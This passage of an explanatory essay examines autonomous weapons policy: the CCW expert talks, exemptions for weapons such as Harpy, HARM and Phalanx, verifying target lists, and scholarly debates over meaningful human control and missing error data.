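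Austria was also disappointed with the experts' text. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and said another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining issues.

The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

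Supporters of a treaty have other ways to pursue one. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to a procedure in the convention that lets a majority of the parties have a conference called to consider a new protocol. States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then agree on strict limits without Russian or American consent, but the limits would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined either of those treaties.

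### Weapons already in service

The December draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" from its definition. This matters for older weapons because many governments own automatic defences or radar-hunting missiles and are unlikely to accept a treaty that would make them scrap their stocks.

If a treaty exempted everything now in service, however, it would not apply to most of the weapons that have killed people by mistake. States would also have a reason to present new weapons as upgrades of old ones. The AARGM-ER has a different body, motor and seeker from the HARM of the 1980s, but it is still officially an AGM-88. The December draft partly addressed this problem by asking states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies and selects targets.

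An exemption for defensive weapons would be narrower, but "defensive" is a loose term. A government that launches a Harpy to protect its army from enemy air defences could call the weapon defensive. The group refused to define autonomous weapons by their purpose, which makes this relabelling harder. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2 drone, put on record that it did not read the text as ruling out autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand.

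The 2008 cluster munitions treaty shows how states can exempt weapons by measurable features instead. It does not ban a munition that contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Some sensor-fuzed munitions meet these conditions. A similar clause for autonomous weapons might exempt a missile that carries one warhead, flies for less than ten minutes and comes down only inside a programmed impact zone. This clause would exempt the newer HARMs but not Harpy.

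Covering existing weapons would also require few changes to the weapons themselves, because most of the limits concern how they are used. A commander can reduce a Harpy's target list, search area and flight time without altering the drone, and can limit how many times a Phalanx fires before someone checks the screen. Requiring supervision would be more expensive, because militaries would have to fit thousands of missiles with radio links or retire them. A treaty that exempted very short flights from this requirement could regulate the use of existing HARMs without banning them.

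Rules on use would not limit stockpiles or exports. The July draft included a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed it, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. But the equivalent paragraph in the December draft applied only to weapons that cannot be used lawfully at all. Harpy can be used lawfully against a military radar in an empty desert, so that paragraph would not have stopped Israel's sale to China.

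### Can anyone verify a target list?

A common objection to limits on target types is that nobody could check whether states comply. The list of targets is a file in the weapon's memory, and a technician can replace it shortly before launch. States also guard these files closely, because an enemy who saw which radar signals a weapon recognises would know what to change. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

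Inspections would work badly even if states allowed them, because an air force could install permitted target lists on its drones before the inspectors arrived and put the forbidden ones back after they left. If it instead left forbidden lists on 5 per cent of a large stock of drones, inspectors who checked 59 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.95.

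Inspectors could learn more from the hardware. A drone whose only seeker is a radio receiver cannot home on a lorry that transmits nothing, whatever its software contains. A camera-guided drone offers no such assurance, because the same camera can be used to identify a missile launcher or a bus. So the objection applies most strongly to the newer weapons. An inspector could confirm from a radar-hunting drone's hardware that it attacks emitters, but often not which ones. Ships' navigation radars, for instance, share a frequency band with many military fire-control radars.

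The objection also sets a higher standard than states apply to other rules of war. Nobody checks pilots' orders in advance for attacks on schools. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, yet armies have not made such lasers a normal weapon. That precedent is only mildly encouraging, because a weapon that finds air-defence batteries is much more useful than one that blinds soldiers, so states would be more tempted to cheat.

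The December draft asked states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations, which leaves the inquiry after an attack to the state that carried it out. A treaty could make such inquiries harder to falsify by having the armed force deposit a digital fingerprint of the target list before each mission. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It would not reveal the list. After a disputed strike, the force could show the file to investigators, who would recalculate the code and compare it with the deposited one. A match would prove that the file was the one the force had deposited. To confirm that the weapon had flown with that file, investigators would also need the weapon's memory, which the warhead may have destroyed.

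The other limits are easier to check from outside than limits on target types. The position of the wreckage shows where a weapon came down, and the victim's radar may show how long a drone circled. A single strike on a civilian radar could be a malfunction or a recognition error, but repeated strikes on the same civilian model would suggest that somebody had put it on the target list.

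## Has the use of these weapons lowered the standard of human control?

Crews have operated automatic defences and radar-hunting weapons for more than 40 years, while diplomats in Geneva are still arguing over what human control should mean. Bode and Watts, two scholars of international relations, think the use of these weapons has already set much of the standard for human control, and that the standard is a poor one.

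Bode and Watts's argument is about norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate. States can write a norm into a treaty, but a norm can also grow out of routine. One navy buys a gun that can fire by itself, others do the same, and after some years officers regard a person watching a screen as normal control, although nobody debated whether that is enough. Bode and Watts believe such an unspoken norm now exists and undercuts the treaty talks, presumably because governments will resist a standard that their own weapons fail.

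They call the resulting control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot think about each target, because the weapons are too fast and too complex. Successive upgrades have also left people with fewer decisions to make, so control means less than it used to. The second claim is about change over time, so supporting it requires evidence of both the earlier and present standards.

An American law illustrates how a standard can weaken without anyone rewriting it. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before ballistic-missile defences use lethal force, but nobody defined the phrase. Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot, concluded that the law had little effect on how the military designed and ran these defences, and that little more than a "warm body" at the controls would satisfy it.

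### Twenty-eight air defences

For their 2021 study, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states had operated. Eleven were short-range weapons such as Phalanx, eleven defended a wider area, as Patriot does, and six were meant to defend against ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts recorded each system's automated functions and upgrades. Where they could, they also recorded two rough proxies for human control: the time the system needs in automatic mode between detecting and engaging a target, and the number of targets it can handle at once.

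Five of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. A supervisor who had to check all 36 within ten seconds would have less than a third of a second for each.

These figures describe the machine, however, and a faster machine can leave its crew more time to decide. If a missile will arrive in 30 seconds, a defence that needs 15 seconds to respond leaves the crew 15 seconds, while one that needs six leaves them 24. Whether they can use that time depends on their orders and the mode they have selected.

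Bode and Watts admit they could not find out much about this. Rules of engagement are mostly secret and change often, and operators may seldom use a system's automatic mode. Governments also conceal what their weapons can do, manufacturers use "autonomous" in different ways, and neither is likely to publicise failed tests. Bode and Watts ask readers to treat the entries as indicative.

They also studied four air-defence systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Besides Aegis and Patriot, these were the Buk that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and the Tor that hit a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020. Because every case ended in disaster, these cases can show how supervision fails but not how often it does.

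The best evidence of a decline comes from the Patriot system. In 1984 crews were advised not to use automatic mode, but by 2003 they routinely used it against ballistic missiles. However, the Army added checks after the shootdowns of 2003, and the Air Force took over the authority to approve shots. The catalogue also includes an upgrade that gave operators more information, an infrared camera for the French Crotale system that, according to its maker, lets the crew tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. Bode and Watts reply that armed forces have adjusted their tactics without asking whether they should keep adding automation. That criticism seems fair, but it is different from the claim that control has steadily weakened.

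### Twenty-four loitering munitions

The 2023 catalogue covers 24 loitering munitions from ten countries, which at least 16 states had acquired. Bode and Watts list radars as the main target of three, and armoured vehicles or people as the main target of the rest. (The table's headings give eight and 13 for these two groups, but its lists contain nine and 12.) In a summary for a Red Cross blog, Bode and Watts counted 14 that can target people and 18 that manufacturers advertise for use in populated areas.

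They then examined the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. In Ukraine they found at least six types in use, with flight times from 15 minutes to six hours, and noted that Russian KUB and Lancet drones had appeared in populated areas. They worried that operators close to the front would accept whatever target the software suggested. They inferred this risk from research on air defences, because nobody had observed the crews.

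Much of the information in the research came from manufacturers, who may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers and play it down to the United Nations. The research could not establish whether armed forces used the autonomous functions they had paid for.

Harpy, one of the oldest designs in the catalogue, gives its operator less control than most of the later ones, so the catalogue does not show a simple decline. Bode and Watts describe direct human approval of targets as a widely accepted principle, and they want states to keep it. But by 2023 the limits on the kinds of target these weapons attack had clearly loosened. An operator must use much more judgement with a weapon that attacks people in a town than with one that attacks radars.

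Human approval of targets has weakened since then. In January 2023 Ukraine's Mykhailo Fedorov called loitering munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step", and by 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were testing drones that choose their own targets. These tests bear out the warning that armed forces would eventually use their drones' latent abilities. They are weaker evidence that earlier weapons had made this acceptable, because jamming would have given both armies a strong reason to do without the operator even if Harpy had never existed.

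### Control through design, training and orders

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, read the same history as a success. They imagine a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. This person lacks meaningful control because they know nothing about the target. Horowitz and Scharre argue that control is meaningful when people make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge that the attack is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training. A crew can meet these conditions with a missile it cannot recall, provided the crew understands how the missile behaves and where it fails.

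They add that any definition which rules out weapons that armed forces now use "without controversy" is impractical. This is close to the process Bode and Watts describe, in which existing weapons determine what people accept as control. The two sides largely agree that practice has set the standard, but disagree about whether it should.

Campaigners have accepted some of these weapons too. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to offer meaningful human control, since they attack munitions in fairly controlled surroundings and a person can override them. Future of Life Institute's *Top myths and facts on human control of autonomous weapons* exempts missile defences from a proposed rule on human control because "their targets are not humans". But Patriot, also a missile defence system, killed three airmen in 2003 after classing their aircraft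 as missiles.

Horowitz and Scharre also write that supervised defences have existed for decades "without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness". But a footnote in the same paper cites the Patriot shootdowns as a real example of an accident for which nobody might be held responsible. A lack of protest is also weak evidence, because outsiders seldom hear about near misses.

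Governments that consider existing law sufficient, including those of the United States and Russia, also rely on control before launch. In War on the Rocks in 2025, Horowitz defended the American exemption for base and ship defences, arguing that ordinary reviews already ensure their safety. He may be right, but outsiders cannot verify that claim.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) take a position between the two. They reject a single rule for every weapon, and think milder control may be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles and for weapons in very limited settings. They object to letting a weapon run without restraint after activation, especially among civilians. Their position fits the record better than approving or condemning all these weapons. It would allow a Phalanx on the open sea, but not a nine-hour Harpy mission over a city.

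### Compared with which human?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier. Real soldiers are afraid, tired and biased, and Heller (2023) argued that these weapons will in time comply with the law of armed conflict better than human soldiers do.

Heller (2025) makes the test explicit in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to his critics. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. Heller expects these weapons to pass the test sooner in the air and at sea than in dense cities, where they may never pass.

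To justify using a Harpy under this strict test, a government would have to compare it with an alternative, such as a Harop whose operator studies the video before attacking the same radar. No government appears to have published such a comparison.

Marta Bo, one of the critics Heller answers, objects that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller points to experiments on decision-making under stress and to figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. Those figures help in assessing infantry, but they are of little use for estimating how often a pilot picks the wrong radar.

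Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, ask whether programming a weapon in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. The question applies to Harpy, whose commander may decide hours before anyone dies. Heller answers that if the machine would kill fewer civilians, rejecting it is ethically problematic. That reply is strong where figures on civilian deaths exist. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, takes no position on whether machines can outperform soldiers.

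Heller concludes that people should be in the loop only when we cannot trust the weapon. It is hard to know when that is. In 2003, Patriot dealt well with real missiles but badly with friendly aircraft, and both looked the same on the screen.

Bo thinks it is more useful to ask how to divide the work between people and machines, since most armed forces combine them. Bode and Watts would agree, and negotiators have begun to discuss it. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, the UN expert group's rolling text now refers to the problem, so the norm is no longer entirely unspoken.

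### Harpy and the philosophers' test

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test of human control that does not depend on anyone watching a screen. The first condition, "tracking", requires the whole system, including its users, to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action. The second, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and can properly answer for the result.

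Suppose a commander sends a Harpy without a radio link to destroy enemy radars before an air raid. The table compares what the commander would want with what the drone would do if circumstances changed after launch.

| Change after launch | What the commander would want | What Harpy does |
|---|---|---|
| The radar switches off | Wait for it to come back on | Breaks off and circles |
| A friendly battery with a listed radar arrives | Spare it | Attacks if it transmits |
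| Refugees camp beside the enemy radar | Reconsider | Attacks |
| The air raid is off | Perhaps call off the attack | Keeps searching |
| A ceasefire begins | Stop | Keeps searching |

Harpy by itself tracks only the first of these changes. Tight limits on area and time make the others less likely to happen before it strikes, so the same drone could pass the test over an empty desert but not over a town.

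Tracing is harder to judge from outside. An analyst may know which civilian radars resemble the targets but not where the drone will fly, while the commander knows the area but not which radars there look like targets. Both can do their jobs without understanding the risk. The commander could answer for the attack if the analyst supplied a list of similar radars in the area beforehand. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that people have the most control over an autonomous weapon early in its development, so investigators should look for responsibility across its whole life.

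### The missing numbers

Few figures are public on how often forces used a weapon or how often it went wrong. Showing that long use has been safe requires those figures, and showing that control has weakened requires them for different periods.

| Weapon | Known use | Known errors | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM over Yugoslavia, 1999 | At least 743 launches | Up to five came down in Bulgaria; no count for Yugoslavia | No count |
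| American Patriots in Iraq, 2003 | 11 engagements | Two friendly aircraft shot down | Several reports, no full count |
| Phalanx | About 850 sold, by one estimate; hours in automatic mode unknown | Three accidents | No count |
| Harpy | No public count of launches | No count | No count |

The accident rate for Phalanx depends on how much time the guns spent in automatic mode, so the figures are less reassuring than they look. Suppose an average of 400 guns were in service over 40 years. If each spent ten days a year in automatic mode, the total is 160,000 gun-days. If each spent only one day a year, the total is 16,000, and the same number of accidents gives a rate ten times higher.

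Known errors are also a biased sample, as with the warship accidents. The critics' case studies leave out the crews who held fire, and the optimists' list of accidents probably leaves out missiles that fell in fields behind enemy lines, where no reporter could find them.

Even honest records from one war might not show whether weapons without an operator make more errors. Suppose a weapon with an operator hits the wrong target in 1 per cent of attacks, and one without an operator does so in 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, analysts would need about 2,300 attacks with each weapon, roughly three times the number of HARMs that NATO fired over Yugoslavia. The two sets of attacks would also have to take place in similar conditions. Crews tend to use automatic modes when attacks are fast or heavy, so a higher error rate in those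 modes might be due to the intensity of the fighting rather than the lack of an operator.

Records of near misses would help because near misses are more common than accidents. The Hoover essay notes that investigators review the logs after an air crash to find out whether the cause was training or a technical fault. Armed forces could do the same each time a crew aborts a shot at a friendly aircraft. They could publish yearly totals of launches, hours in automatic mode and mistaken targets without revealing which signals a weapon recognises.

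Even a good record for the older weapons would be weak evidence about drones that recognise images. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI into more settings than the earlier, more bounded weapons were used in. Many of these drones can work with or without an operator's approval, so the two modes can be compared directly. Staff at a test range could test the same drone in both modes against the same mixture of targets and civilian vehicles, a few thousand times in simulation and a few dozen times in the air, and count the mistakes.
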